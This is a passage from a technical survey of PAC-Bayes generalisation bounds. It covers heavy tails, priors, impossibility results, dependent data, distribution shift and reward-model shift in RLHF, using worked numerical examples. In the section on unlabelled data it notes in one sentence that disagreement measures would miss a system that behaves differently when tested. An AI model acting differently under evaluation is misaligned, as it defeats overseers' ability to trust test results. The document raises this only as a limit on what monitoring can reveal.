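The χ² divergence also loosens the finite-variance bound. If a uniform prior covers M models and the posterior puts all its mass on one, the KL divergence is log M but 1 + χ² is M. For a loss with variance 1, a million models, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the finite-variance gap is 45. If the loss is sub-Gaussian with the same variance and the best λ is chosen in advance, the gap is 0.058.

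This bound also has a different minimiser. Alquier notes that the best posterior has an explicit form, and a short calculation shows that it weights each model by π(θ) times the amount by which its empirical risk is below some threshold, with zero weight above the threshold. Relative to the prior, the weights fall linearly as empirical risk rises, rather than exponentially as in the Gibbs posterior. The optimality of the Gibbs posterior is therefore specific to bounds that use the KL divergence, and someone who assumes only finite variance doesn't have that reason to prefer it.

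### Cheaper ways to handle heavy tails

Truncation, which Alquier studied in a doctoral thesis, splits each loss at a cut-off of n/λ. The part below the cut-off is bounded, so the usual proof covers it. The part above adds a term for the expected excess over the cut-off, which depends on the unknown distribution. This term is small when the loss has light tails. If the loss has finite moments only up to order s, Alquier's upper bound on the term is of order (λ/n)^(s−1), which shrinks only like n^(−1/4) when λ = √n and s = 1.5.

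Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, changes the empirical risk instead. Each loss ℓ is replaced by sψ(ℓ/s), where

ψ(u) = u − u³/6 for |u| ≤ √2

and ψ is constant beyond that range. The scale s grows with the sample: with n = 10,000, a second moment (the average squared loss) of 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 41. A loss of 1 then counts as almost exactly 1, a loss of 10 counts as 9.9, and a loss of 1,000 counts as 39. For a single model fixed in advance, Holland proves that this average is nearly as accurate as if the losses were normal, though all that is known is a limit on the second moment.

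The PAC-Bayes version assumes that the first three moments are finite. Its gap is

( KL(ρ‖π) + M₂ + ½ log(8πM₂/δ²) + ν − 1 ) / √n

plus a term of order 1/n. M₂ is a known limit on the second moment, the π inside the logarithm is the number 3.14…, and ν measures the quality of the prior. The failure probability is back inside a logarithm, and a Gibbs posterior is again the minimiser, with λ = √n and the softened risk in place of r. But ν depends on the true risks, so the user cannot compute it. Alquier adds that it slows the rate when the losses are not sub-Gaussian.

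Losses that are never negative allow a simpler argument. An upper limit on risk has to guard only against samples that make a model look better than it is, and a few huge losses in the sample do the opposite. Because e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, a loss with second moment at most M₂ satisfies

E_S[ exp( λ(R − r) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²M₂/(2n) )

and the rest of the usual proof goes through, with log(1/δ) intact.

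The same inequality leads to the supermartingale bounds. Each example contributes a factor exp(t(R − ℓᵢ) − t²M₂/2), with t = λ/n held fixed. Each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the running product is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its current one. By Ville's inequality, an extension of Markov's, the probability that the product ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. The resulting bound holds at every sample size at once, so a user can keep collecting data and stop at any time. Haddouche and Guedj published a bound of this kind in 2023. According to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, it requires only a bounded second moment but needs its parameter fixed in advance. Their own second-moment bound removes that restriction. They also show that any PAC-Bayes bound becomes valid at all sample sizes if one splits δ among them, which loosens the bound only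 slightly when δ is inside a logarithm.

The next table compares the gaps when n = 10,000, the posterior equals the prior, and the variance or second moment is at most 1. The entry for Holland's bound uses ν = 1, the value ν would have if the softened risks were exact, and omits the 1/n term.

| Bound | Assumption on the loss | Gap at δ = 0.05 | Gap at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, λ fixed in advance | Tails as light as a normal's | 0.024 | 0.037 |
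| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, any λ | Same | 0.051 | 0.059 |
| Alquier and Guedj | Finite variance | 0.045 | 0.32 |
| Holland | Three finite moments | 0.056 | 0.095 |
| One-sided argument, λ fixed in advance | Non-negative, finite second moment | 0.024 | 0.037 |

The last row reduces the assumption to a single number, M₂, but that number has to come from somewhere other than the sample. The model that fails once in a million cases has a second moment of 1,000,000, so its gap at δ = 0.05 is about 24, which is valid but too large to be useful. A user who assumed M₂ = 1 would get a gap of 0.024, which is false, and could not detect the error from the 10,000 zeros.

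### When log-loss is the wrong thing to bound

Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Variational Approximations for Robust Bayesian Inference via Rho-Posteriors*, use an example of Birgé's in which log-loss is the problem. Almost all the data are uniform between 0 and 0.1, but on average two of the n observations fall between 0.1 and 0.9. The candidate models are uniform distributions from 0 to θ. Setting θ = 0.1 fits nearly all the data very well, but a single observation above 0.1 makes its log-loss infinite. Maximum likelihood therefore sets θ to the largest observation, and its error does not go to zero as n grows.

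Tempering does not help here, because an infinite loss stays infinite when multiplied by any positive η. Khribch and Alquier instead compare models in pairs, through a function of their likelihood ratio x,

ψ(x) = (√x − 1) / (√x + 1)

which behaves like a rescaled logarithm near x = 1 but always lies between −1 and 1. Each model's loss is then a soft version of its worst comparison with any competitor, and the Gibbs posterior uses that loss. The method was impractical in its exact form, so they also analyse a variational approximation that one can compute.

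Their guarantee concerns the Hellinger distance between a model's distribution and the true one, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It does not bound the risk for a user whose actual loss is the log-loss. In the example, θ = 0.1 is very close to the truth in Hellinger distance but has infinite risk under log-loss.

### A bad prior loosens the limit and distorts the weights

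If a posterior puts all its weight on one model θ, the KL divergence is log(1/π(θ)). McAllester's earliest theorem, which Holland restates, makes the cost explicit. For a countable set of models and the 0-1 loss, with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √( ( log(1/π(θ)) + log(1/δ) ) / 2n )

Classifier A gets a limit of 20.5% with a quarter of the prior weight and 30.5% with a prior weight of one in a million. Both limits are valid. The limit rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the prior weight. With 200 examples, A's prior weight would have to fall to about 10^(−139) before the limit reached 100%. If the prior weight is exactly zero, the bound gives no useful limit, however many examples there are.

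A poor prior can distort the posterior weights without making the limit invalid. Suppose the prior gives A, B and C a billionth each and the rest to D, which errs half the time. At λ = 40, D gets 99% of the posterior weight, although A made 20 errors and D made 100. The simple bound gives a limit of 60% on the average risk. At λ = 80 the data outweigh the prior, A has 83% of the weight, as it did under the uniform prior, and the limit is 44%. Both limits are valid, but anyone who read the 99% at λ = 40 as confidence in D would be badly misled.

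### Using data to choose the prior

Using the data to choose a better prior voids the guarantee if the same data then enter the bound. Suppose a million classifiers all guess at random, and someone picks the one with the fewest errors on the 200 questions. It will have made about 66, or 33%. If the prior then puts all its weight on this classifier, the KL divergence is zero and the formula gives a limit of 42%. The true error rate is 50%, and this "95% limit" would fall below it on nearly every dataset. A uniform prior over the million classifiers, which doesn't depend on the data, gives a correct limit of 53%.

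Sample splitting uses one part of the data to choose the prior and only the other part to compute the empirical risk in the bound. Given the first part, the prior does not depend on the second, so the proof of the bound applies unchanged. The posterior may still depend on all the data.

Whether splitting the data this way tightens the bound depends on the number of candidates. For the four classifiers, using 100 questions to settle the prior on A and the other 100 (with 10 errors) to compute the bound gives a limit of 22.2%, which is worse than the 20.5% from a uniform prior and all 200 questions. If A is instead among a million random guessers, 100 questions are still plenty to pick it out, so the split limit remains 22.2%, while the uniform prior with all 200 questions gives 30.5%. For an even split in which the first half identifies the model, the two limits are equal when there are 1/δ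 candidates, which is 20 here. In the extreme case, the prior puts all its weight on the finished model, and the bound becomes an ordinary limit from a held-out test set.

Another approach uses all the data both to choose the prior and to compute the bound, but limits how strongly the prior can depend on them. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) proposes choosing the prior with a differentially private algorithm, meaning that swapping one example changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, for some small ε. The usual proof swaps the average over the prior with the average over samples. That step is no longer exact when the prior depends on the sample, but a private prior depends on it so weakly that a penalty, which grows with ε, can make up the difference. A Gibbs posterior is private when η is small. Under the 0-1 loss,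 swapping one example changes a model's exponential factor by at most a factor of e^η and the normalising sum by at most the same factor, so the model's weight changes by at most a factor of e^(2η).

Catoni's localisation uses a prior proportional to π(θ) exp(−βR(θ)), where R is the true risk, so the prior already favours models with low risk. The prior is valid because R depends on the data distribution and not on the sample. It cannot be computed, since R is unknown, but oracle inequalities may contain unknown quantities. Alquier shows that localisation removes a factor of log n from the rates for models with a fixed number of parameters, provided that the models satisfy a condition on their dimension.

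Suppose that ten of a million models never err and the others err at least 5% of the time. With 10,000 examples, Alquier's standard fast-rate inequality limits the Gibbs posterior's expected error to 0.55%, and the localised one limits it to 0.18%. The standard bound depends on the log of the total number of models, M, while the localised bound effectively depends only on the ten that are hard to tell apart. Computing a certificate from the localised bound also requires estimating the true risks in the prior from the data.

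### A class that PAC-Bayes bounds cannot handle

*A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) proved that even a cleverly chosen prior cannot always make the bound informative. The counterexample is a very simple learning problem. The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to N, and each classifier has a threshold k, outputting −1 for inputs up to k and +1 for inputs above it. A true threshold determines the labels, with no noise.

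Whatever the size of N, fewer than 50 examples are enough for any threshold that fits them to have an error below 25% with 99% confidence. Yet for every learning algorithm, fixed sample size and bound on the KL divergence, there are some N and some distribution of inputs for which, with probability at least 1/16, either the KL divergence exceeds that bound or the error exceeds 25%. This holds for any prior, including one tailored to that distribution.

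Suppose, for example, that N is 10^100, the inputs are spread evenly, the true threshold is in the middle, and the learner reports the largest of its 50 examples with the label −1. Its average error is about 2%. But the reported threshold lands almost anywhere in a stretch of about N/50 numbers, and no single prior can give much weight to each of them. Even with the best possible prior, the average KL divergence is at least 227, and at that value the Seeger–Maurer limit on the error is 99%.

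This learner is easy to fix if we know that the inputs are evenly spread. It could choose among, say, 20 evenly spaced thresholds, which would keep the KL term to at most log 20, or about 3. But this fails on a distribution whose inputs all lie between two neighbouring thresholds on the list. Livni and Moran therefore had to tailor the hard distribution to the algorithm. They use Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns in any large enough structure, to find a set of inputs on which the algorithm reacts only to the order of its examples, not their values. Somewhere between two neighbouring examples, its output must jump from mostly −1 to mostly +1. Moving one of those examples moves the jump, and there are too many possible positions for one prior to cover all the resulting posteriors.

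The result means that the KL divergence is sometimes the wrong measure of what the learner took from the data. The bounds still hold, and the learner may still generalise well. A sharper formula does not help, since Seeger's and Catoni's bounds contain the same divergence. The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) records the objections that the paper analysed a loose bound and that a one-dimensional problem is of little practical interest. The authors replied that Seeger's bound can fail too, and that the result covers any class that contains one-dimensional thresholds, such as linear classifiers with many inputs.

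A more serious limitation, which Livni and Moran call perhaps the biggest caveat, is that their theorem only requires the sample size to grow at least like log*(N), the number of times one must take a logarithm, starting from N, to reach 1 or below. With base-2 logarithms, log* of 10^80 is 5. On a computer with 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all 2^64 thresholds gives a KL term of only about 44. With 1,000 examples and no training errors, the Seeger–Maurer limit is then 5.0%. A direct argument for thresholds gives 0.37%, so the PAC-Bayes bound is loose but far from vacuous.

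*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) avoids the impossibility by letting the prior depend on the real sample pooled with a second "ghost" sample, but not on which examples are real. Thresholds can label 2n points in at most 2n + 1 ways, so with a uniform prior over those labellings the KL term is at most log(2n + 1), or 7.6 for n = 1,000, regardless of N. The same reasoning gives informative bounds for every class with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in all possible ways. These are exactly the classes learnable in Valiant's sense.

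For ordinary priors, the obstacle extends beyond thresholds. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) proves that if an algorithm can learn a class while keeping the KL divergence under control, even with a different prior for each distribution, then the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner who must predict one example at a time. For thresholds on 1 to N, an adversary can use binary search to force about log₂ N mistakes, so the dimension is infinite when N is unlimited.

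### With few data, the fixed costs dominate

The impossibility result concerns an unbounded KL divergence, but with a small sample, a PAC-Bayes bound can be loose even if the divergence is tiny. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe the Seeger–Maurer and Catoni bounds as two of the tightest known for bounded losses, citing *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong and colleagues, 2021). They also prove that the Seeger–Maurer bound equals Catoni's bound with the best λ chosen after seeing the data, if Catoni's log(1/δ) term is increased to the Seeger–Maurer version.

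Suppose a classifier errs on 3 of 30 examples and δ = 0.05. If it was the only candidate, the exact binomial calculation bounds its error rate at 23.9%. If it was one of four under a uniform prior, Catoni's bound gives 33.0% at best, when the user has fixed the ideal λ beforehand. The Seeger–Maurer bound, which doesn't require fixing λ, gives 40.0%. Choosing among four candidates accounts for only part of the gap between 23.9% and 40.0%, since the Seeger–Maurer bound would be 36.1% even with one candidate and so no KL divergence. The rest of the gap comes from the exponential inequality in the proof and the extra 2√n inside the logarithm. With thousands of examples these two effects become small, and the KL divergence determines whether the bound is informative.

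### Counting effective dimensions instead of parameters

For a model with d parameters and n training examples, the standard complexity term is (d/2) log n, which is too large to be useful when d far exceeds n. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* replaces d/2 with a number that can be much smaller. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, studies models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

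The guarantee depends on how much prior weight lies close to the best model. Let k be the power such that the prior weight of the models within ε of the lowest risk shrinks like ε^k, apart from logarithmic factors. In an ordinary model with d parameters, the excess risk is roughly quadratic in each parameter, so the models within ε form a ball of radius √ε in d dimensions, and k = d/2. The exponent can be smaller. Suppose a model has two parameters a and b, each between 0 and 1, and predicts the product ab when the right answer is 0. Its excess risk (ab)² is small whenever either parameter is small, so the models within ε fill a wide band along two edges of the square. At ε = 0.0001 the band covers 5.6% of the square, whereas the region would cover 0.008% if the excess risk were a² + b². The corresponding penalties, which are the negative natural logarithms of these fractions, are 2.9 and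 9.5. The product model has k = 1/2, as if it had a single parameter. Specialists call k the real log canonical threshold, and it never exceeds d/2.

The theorem applies to Gibbs posteriors with a small enough η. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average excess risk over the best model is at most

2 / ( (1 − ηL/2) η n ) × [ k log n + log(2/δ) + constant ]

L comes from an assumption like Bernstein's condition. The paper verifies it for squared error with capped predictions and sub-Gaussian noise, and for logistic loss when no label is nearly certain and the predictions are close to the best ones.

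For fully connected neural networks with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero), k is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that reproduces the true function. Suppose a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output generated the data up to noise. It has 61 parameters, so k is at most 30.5. If we fit a network with 1,000 hidden units and 12,001 parameters to these data, the log n term is at most 30.5 log n, compared with about 6,000 log n in the textbook formula.

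The paper's example with an exact value of k is matrix completion, which estimates a large table from some of its entries. For 10,000 users, 20 products, a true table of rank 2 (two underlying patterns of taste), and a model that allows 10 patterns, the formula gives k = 10,090. The model has 100,200 parameters, and half that number is 50,100.

Only the coefficient of log n shrinks. For matrix completion, the paper's upper limit on the remaining constant grows like the square of the number of allowed patterns times the sum of the table's dimensions, with a further logarithm. In the example, this is about a million before the logarithm, while k log n is about 140,000 for a million observations. The bound therefore does not yet explain good performance at realistic sample sizes, although its constants may be far from the best possible. For neural networks, the constant does not depend on n,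 but the theorem gives no value for it.

The user cannot compute the limit either, because k depends on the true table or the true network. The neural network result also assumes that a network in the model generated the data. The theorem is therefore an oracle inequality and provides no certificate.

The theorem also excludes Bayes' rule for squared error, the case it was meant to explain. It requires η to be less than 1/(16B² + 2σ²), where B is the cap on predictions and σ² is the noise variance, but Bayes' rule with normal noise corresponds to η = 1/(2σ²). With B = σ = 1, η must be less than one-ninth of the Bayesian value, so the guarantee covers only posteriors much more spread out than the Bayesian one.

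## What is proved when the data are not independent draws from one source

The 20.2% limit for the four classifiers relies on i.i.d. data in two ways. Hoeffding's inequality requires the 200 questions to be independent, and the risk R(θ) describes future cases only if they come from the same source as the sample. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

Suppose a sample of 200 questions contains only 20 different ones, each asked ten times. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the formula with n = 200 and δ = 0.05 puts the true error rate at most 8.7 points above the measured one. Only 20 of the draws are independent, so the correct gap is 27.4 points. Now suppose the 200 questions are independent, but the source is three-quarters English and one-quarter French, and next year's source will be half and half. The 8.7-point gap is correct for this year's mix, but next year's true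 error rate could be up to 25 points higher than this year's.

### Dependence within the sample

The older way to handle dependence is to assume that the sequence gradually forgets its past, a property called mixing. One measure of it is φ(k), the most that knowing the sequence up to now can change the probability of any event k or more steps ahead. Karagulyan and Alquier (2026), in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains*, restate a bound from 2013 that keeps the simple PAC-Bayes formula but replaces C², the squared range of the loss, with

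C² ( 1 + 2[ φ(1) + φ(2) + … ] )²

If φ(k) = 0.9^k / 2, the factor in parentheses is 10. The best achievable gap is then ten times as large, as if only one example in a hundred counted.

The constant φ is unknown for real sequences. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for dependent data all contained a constant like it, and users had to assume a value. If that value is too optimistic, the bound is invalid. Karagulyan and Alquier instead estimate the constant for Markov chains, which are sequences whose next state depends only on the present one.

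Their constant is the pseudo-spectral gap γ, which is 1 for independent draws and close to 0 for a chain that forgets slowly. To compute it, one runs the chain k steps forward and k steps backward, takes 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the combined step, divides by k, and keeps the largest value over all k. A chain that switches between two states and stays put 95% of the time has γ = 0.19. For a chain that starts in its long-run distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

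E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[r] + 2λC²(1 + 1/(nγ)) / (n − 10λ) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) ) / (λγ)

for any λ below n/10 chosen in advance. Karagulyan and Alquier call nγ the effective sample size. The constants are also worse than Hoeffding's. For 20 classifiers, 10,000 examples, the 0-1 loss and δ = 0.05, the i.i.d. gap is 1.7 points. The Markov bound gives 7.5 points at γ = 1, where the draws really are independent, and 19 points at γ = 0.19. At γ = 0.01 it is vacuous.

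When the chain has finitely many states, a user can estimate γ by building a transition matrix from the observed transition counts and computing its gap. Karagulyan and Alquier tested this on simulated chains with 4 to 100 states and samples of 10 to 10,000. They blended independent draws with a chain that rarely leaves two of its states (with probability 0.01 for one and 0.001 for the other), so that γ ranged from 1 to nearly 0. Because they knew each transition matrix, they could compare the bounds computed from the estimated and true γ. The two bounds were nearly equal for large samples. For small samples they differed, but both were vacuous. The estimate was worst when γ was small, which is when an error matters most.

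These simulations support the estimator more than they support the guarantee. The experiments set the theorem's tolerance ε to 0.1/n^(1/3). With that tolerance, 20 classifiers and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires more than 14 million observations, but the largest sample had 10,000. The formula for the probability that the estimate is off also contains an unspecified constant and properties of the unknown chain, such as the frequency of its rarest state.

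No such estimate exists for infinitely many states without stronger assumptions, since a state that the sample never visited might trap the chain for a very long time. Karagulyan and Alquier cover one infinite case, where each value is a constant a times the previous one, plus standard normal noise. Then γ = 1 − a², which can be estimated from the variance of the sequence. The guarantee again requires a lot of data. At a = 0.5, about 2.9 million observations are needed to be 95% sure of γ to within 10%.

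Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy for choosing actions from rewards, always produces dependent data, because each action affects the next state. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, bound the expected total reward of such a policy using the mixing time τ, roughly the number of steps the process needs to forget where it started. Later rewards count for less, by a factor g per step. For rewards between 0 and 1 and T long episodes, their gap is

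√( τ ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(√2/δ) ) / ( T(1 − g²) ) )

With g = 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. If τ = 100, the KL divergence is 10 and T = 1,000, the gap is 8.2. The data requirement grows like 1/(1 − g), compared with 1/(1 − g)⁴ for an earlier bound. At g = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 100 million.

Zitouni and colleagues estimate τ from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards decays. Estimating τ as 1 instead of 100 would shrink the gap from 8.2 to 0.8 and make the certificate false. They therefore check the correlation of several signals, start from a cautious value and never let the estimate fall. On a simulated running robot, they also fixed τ at values from 1 to 1,000 and found that the bound remained informative even when τ was far too high. These precautions are sensible but do not produce an upper confidence limit on τ, so the 95% guarantee depends on the estimate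 being high enough.

### Martingale conditions and repeated checks

The supermartingale argument used for non-negative losses extends to dependent data without a mixing constant. Let Rᵢ(θ) be the expected loss of model θ on example i given all the earlier examples, and let ℓᵢ be its observed loss. For the 0-1 loss, Hoeffding's inequality applies to each example conditionally on the earlier ones, so the running product of exp(η(Rᵢ − ℓᵢ) − η²/8) is a supermartingale however strongly the examples depend on one another.

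Chugg, Wang and Ramdas turned this idea into a general recipe, which Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, summarise. It is the usual PAC-Bayes proof with Ville's inequality in place of Markov's. For the 0-1 loss and an η fixed in advance, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, at every sample size n and for every posterior,

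(1/n) Σ E_ρ[Rᵢ] ≤ E_ρ[r] + η/8 + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) ) / (ηn)

The right-hand side is Catoni's simple bound with λ = ηn. If the data are i.i.d., every Rᵢ equals R and the left-hand side is the usual average risk. Otherwise, the left-hand side is the average expected loss over past steps. For a weather model evaluated on 200 consecutive days, a low bound means that its average expected loss on those days was low, given what came before each of them. Extending that to next winter requires a further assumption.

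The guarantee of a fixed-sample limit does not cover rechecking it as results arrive. For a single classifier, the gap between the limit and the observed average shrinks like 1/√n. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the running average keeps deviating from the true mean by about √(2σ² log log n / n), where σ² is the variance of the loss. Since log log n eventually exceeds any constant, a person who recomputed the limit forever would be certain to see it fail. The recipe avoids this if η is fixed beforehand. The 20.2% limit used λ = 80 on 200 questions, so η = 80/200 = 0.4, and under that condition it remains valid for someone who checked after every question.

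The drawback is that the η/8 term, here 5 points, does not shrink as n grows. A common remedy, called peeling, splits δ among blocks of sample sizes. Enabe and Provasi use blocks that start at 100, 200, 400 and so on, with shares δ/2, δ/4, δ/8. In a simulation with a known risk of about 0.02, their limit was 0.08 to 0.12 at n = 100 and 0.03 to 0.05 at n = 1,000, and it never fell below the true risk in 100 repetitions. They give the loosening from peeling as √(log log n), but shares that halve with every doubling of n add a term of order log n to the KL divergence. A log log n term would require shares that shrink more slowly, for example like 1/k² for block k.

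For time series, *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) uses Freedman's inequality, which replaces the range of the loss with its variance given the past. Suppose there are 200 examples, δ = 0.05, and all the posterior weight is on one of four classifiers with equal prior weight. If the chance of an error is 10% at every step, the gap is 9.6 points, compared with 13.9 for the corresponding i.i.d. formula. But the user does not observe the conditional variance, and the only safe value for a 0-1 loss is the maximum, 1/4, which gives a gap of 15.2 points.

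### When the new cases come from a different source

A certificate about one source implies nothing about another without some link between them. A limit on the errors in one fixed generator's answers, for example, does not cover a different generator. The simplest link is the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. Let Q be the old source, P the new one, and z an example with its correct answer. For a loss between 0 and 1,

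R_P(θ) − R_Q(θ) = Σ ( P(z) − Q(z) ) ℓ(θ, z) ≤ Σ over z with P(z) > Q(z) of ( P(z) − Q(z) ) = TV(P, Q)

The inequality drops the negative terms and sets the loss to 1 in the others, so the risk on the new source is at most the old risk plus the distance. In the two-language example, if only the mix changes, the distance is 0.25 and the limit rises from 20.2% to 45.2%. The inequality cannot be improved without further assumptions, because a classifier might be right on all English questions and wrong on all French ones.

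The distance covers the correct answers as well as the inputs, so measuring it requires labelled examples from the new source. Even labelled examples generally give only a lower limit. If the share of patients over 70 rises from 20% to 45%, the distance is at least 0.25, but it could be larger because the sources may also differ in ways nobody measured. With continuous inputs and no further assumptions, no finite sample can rule out a distance of 1.

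### Reweighting the old data

A sharper method uses the ratio w(z) = P(z)/Q(z). Multiplying and dividing by Q(z) gives

R_P(θ) = Σ P(z) ℓ(θ, z) = Σ Q(z) w(z) ℓ(θ, z)

The risk on the new source is therefore the average of the weighted loss wℓ on the old source, which the old data can estimate. In the language example, w is 2/3 for English and 2 for French. Suppose the sample has 150 English and 50 French questions. A made 8 of its 20 errors in English and 12 in French, B made 20 in English and 4 in French, and the errors of C and D are split between the languages in the same proportion as the questions. The weighted error rates are then 14.7% for A and 10.7% for B. At λ = 40, the Gibbs posterior built on these rates gives A 16% of the weight and B 82%, compared with 68% and 31% in the original posterior. The simple bound, with a range of 2 instead of 1, limits the average risk on the new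 source to 31.1%, below the 45.2% from the total variation distance.

Large ratios are expensive. With 100 models, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap for a loss in [0, 1] is

√( log(100/0.05) / 2,000 ) = 0.062

If w can be as high as 10, the weighted loss ranges from 0 to 10 and the gap grows tenfold, to 0.62. Reducing it to 0.062 would take 100,000 examples. A bound based on the second moment is somewhat tighter. Since w averages 1 and is at most 10, the average of w² is at most 10, and the one-sided argument for non-negative losses gives a gap of 0.39.

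The average of w² also determines how many examples effectively remain. In Enabe and Provasi's example, both sources are normal with standard deviation 1 and the new mean is higher by μ. The effective share of the sample is then e^(−μ²), so 10,000 examples count as about 7,800 at μ = 0.5 and about 180 at μ = 2. If the new source contains cases that the old one never produces, w is infinite there and reweighting fails. Reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset has the same problem. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the data do not cover what the target policy does.

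Anyone without labels from the new source must assume covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the relation between input and answer does not. The ratio w then depends only on the inputs, and unlabelled inputs from both sources are enough to estimate it. Error in the estimate ŵ adds a bias of at most the average of |w − ŵ| under the old source, and more old data does not reduce this bias.

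Enabe and Provasi train a neural network to estimate the ratio and force its average weight to be 1, as it must be for a true ratio. In the normal example with μ = 0.5, where the true ratio is known, an unconstrained network matched every average they checked but had a root-mean-square error of 0.127. The constraints reduced the error to 0.080, still above their target of 0.05. For a classifier with a 10% error rate on the old source, an error of 0.080 could bias the estimated risk by up to 2.5 percentage points. On real data the true ratio is unknown, so nobody can compute this limit.

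They then tried the method on real shifts. In one task, they predicted whether a bank's customers would subscribe to a product, with early months as the old source and later months as the new one. In the other, they predicted income in one US state from data on another, for five pairs of states. They repeated each task ten times and checked whether a nominal 95% limit exceeded the error rate on held-out data from the new source.

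| Old source → new source | Change in share of positive labels | Limits that held |
|---|---|---|
| New York → Vermont, Texas → Wyoming, California → New York | About none | 100% |
| Florida → Alaska | 6 points | 40% |
| California → South Dakota | 14 points | 30% |
| Bank, early → late months | 42 points | 0% |

Enabe and Provasi attribute the failures to a changed relation between inputs and answers. This is plausible, particularly for the bank, where the share of subscribers rose from 8.7% to 50.6%, but a change in the inputs alone can also change that share. Their certificate capped all weights at 5, which lowers the weighted loss and can make the limit too low even if the covariate-shift assumption holds. Six tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

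Capping the weights is safe in the reinforcement-learning bound because they multiply rewards. A cap can only lower the estimated reward, and a lower limit on reward remains valid if the estimate is too low. The ratio is also easier to obtain there. Zitouni and colleagues reuse episodes from one policy to evaluate another, and the environment's unknown probabilities cancel in the ratio, leaving only the probabilities that the two policies give to the actions. But an episode's ratio is the product of the ratios at its steps, so a ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives an episode ratio of about 13,800.

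### What unlabelled cases can reveal

Domain-adaptation bounds, which Germain and co-authors published in 2013 and 2020, start from an exact identity for yes-or-no questions. Draw two models from the posterior. If they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and by symmetry each is equally likely to be that one. The average risk is therefore half the probability that they disagree, d, plus the probability that both are wrong, e. This holds on each source, so

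E_ρ[R_P] − E_ρ[R_Q] = ½( d_P − d_Q ) + ( e_P − e_Q )

Huang and colleagues state the resulting bound, which adds the absolute values of the two differences to an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound for the old source. A few thousand unlabeled inputs from the new source are enough to estimate the disagreement d_P accurately. Estimating e_P, the rate of shared errors, requires labels from the new source. Without them, the user has to assume that shared errors are no more common than in the old source.

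That assumption matters more the more certain the posterior looks. Two models drawn at λ = 40 can disagree on at most 44% of questions, because the two draws are often the same classifier, so disagreement can reveal at most 22 points of extra risk. At λ = 200, A has 98% of the weight, and disagreement can reveal at most 1.8 points. If A then fails on half of the new questions, nearly all of the increase in risk comes from errors that both draws make, which unlabelled data do not reveal. The same would be true of a system that behaves differently when it is being tested.

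Huang and colleagues use the disagreement term as an early warning in forecasting, where the right answers arrive late. They replace disagreement with a measure of how much the predictions differ, which they say regularises training and is not the exact quantity in the theorem. The number their method minimises is therefore not a guaranteed bound on the error in the new period. A small labelled sample from the new source would give such a bound: for one classifier fixed in advance, 100 labelled examples limit the true error rate to 12.2 percentage points above the measured one at δ = 0.05, whatever the old source was.

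### Reward models under shift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce responses that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. People's preferences between earlier responses train the reward model. As the language model changes, it produces responses that are rare in the preference data, and there the scores may be wrong. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the effect with the reweighting identity and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. On the new responses, the average error of the reward model is at most

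√( E[w²] ) × √( E[(score − true reward)²] )

where both averages are over the distribution of the preference data. They add this term to a PAC-Bayes bound for the sampling error. Evaluating the language model on more prompts reduces the sampling error but does not affect this term.

Both factors are hard to obtain. For the first, one can calculate the probability that each language model gives to a response, but the ratio between a prompt's probability among users and its probability in the preference data is unknown. The average of w² also depends heavily on rare responses that a sample of preference data may not contain. The second factor requires the true reward, and Tang and colleagues note that preference labels typically do not reveal it directly.

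The first factor, the square root of E[w²], can be very large even after moderate training. By Jensen's inequality, E[w²] is at least e^KL, where KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the one the preference data came from. A divergence of 10 makes the first factor at least e⁵, about 148. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is then vacuous unless the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution is below 0.007.

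## Simulations with a known truth: do Gibbs posteriors cover it as often as they say?

At λ = 200, the Gibbs posterior gives classifier A 98% of the weight and B 2%, although A made only four fewer errors, which is weak evidence if the two never err on the same question. To calculate how often such a weight misleads, suppose that one of two classifiers has a true error rate of 10% and the other 12%, that they never err on the same question, and that each is equally likely to be the better one. At η = 1, one of them gets at least 98% of the weight in about two-thirds of all samples of 200 questions. In about one in five of those samples, that classifier is the worse one. A certificate of 20% or 25% would still hold every time, because the average risk never exceeds 12%.

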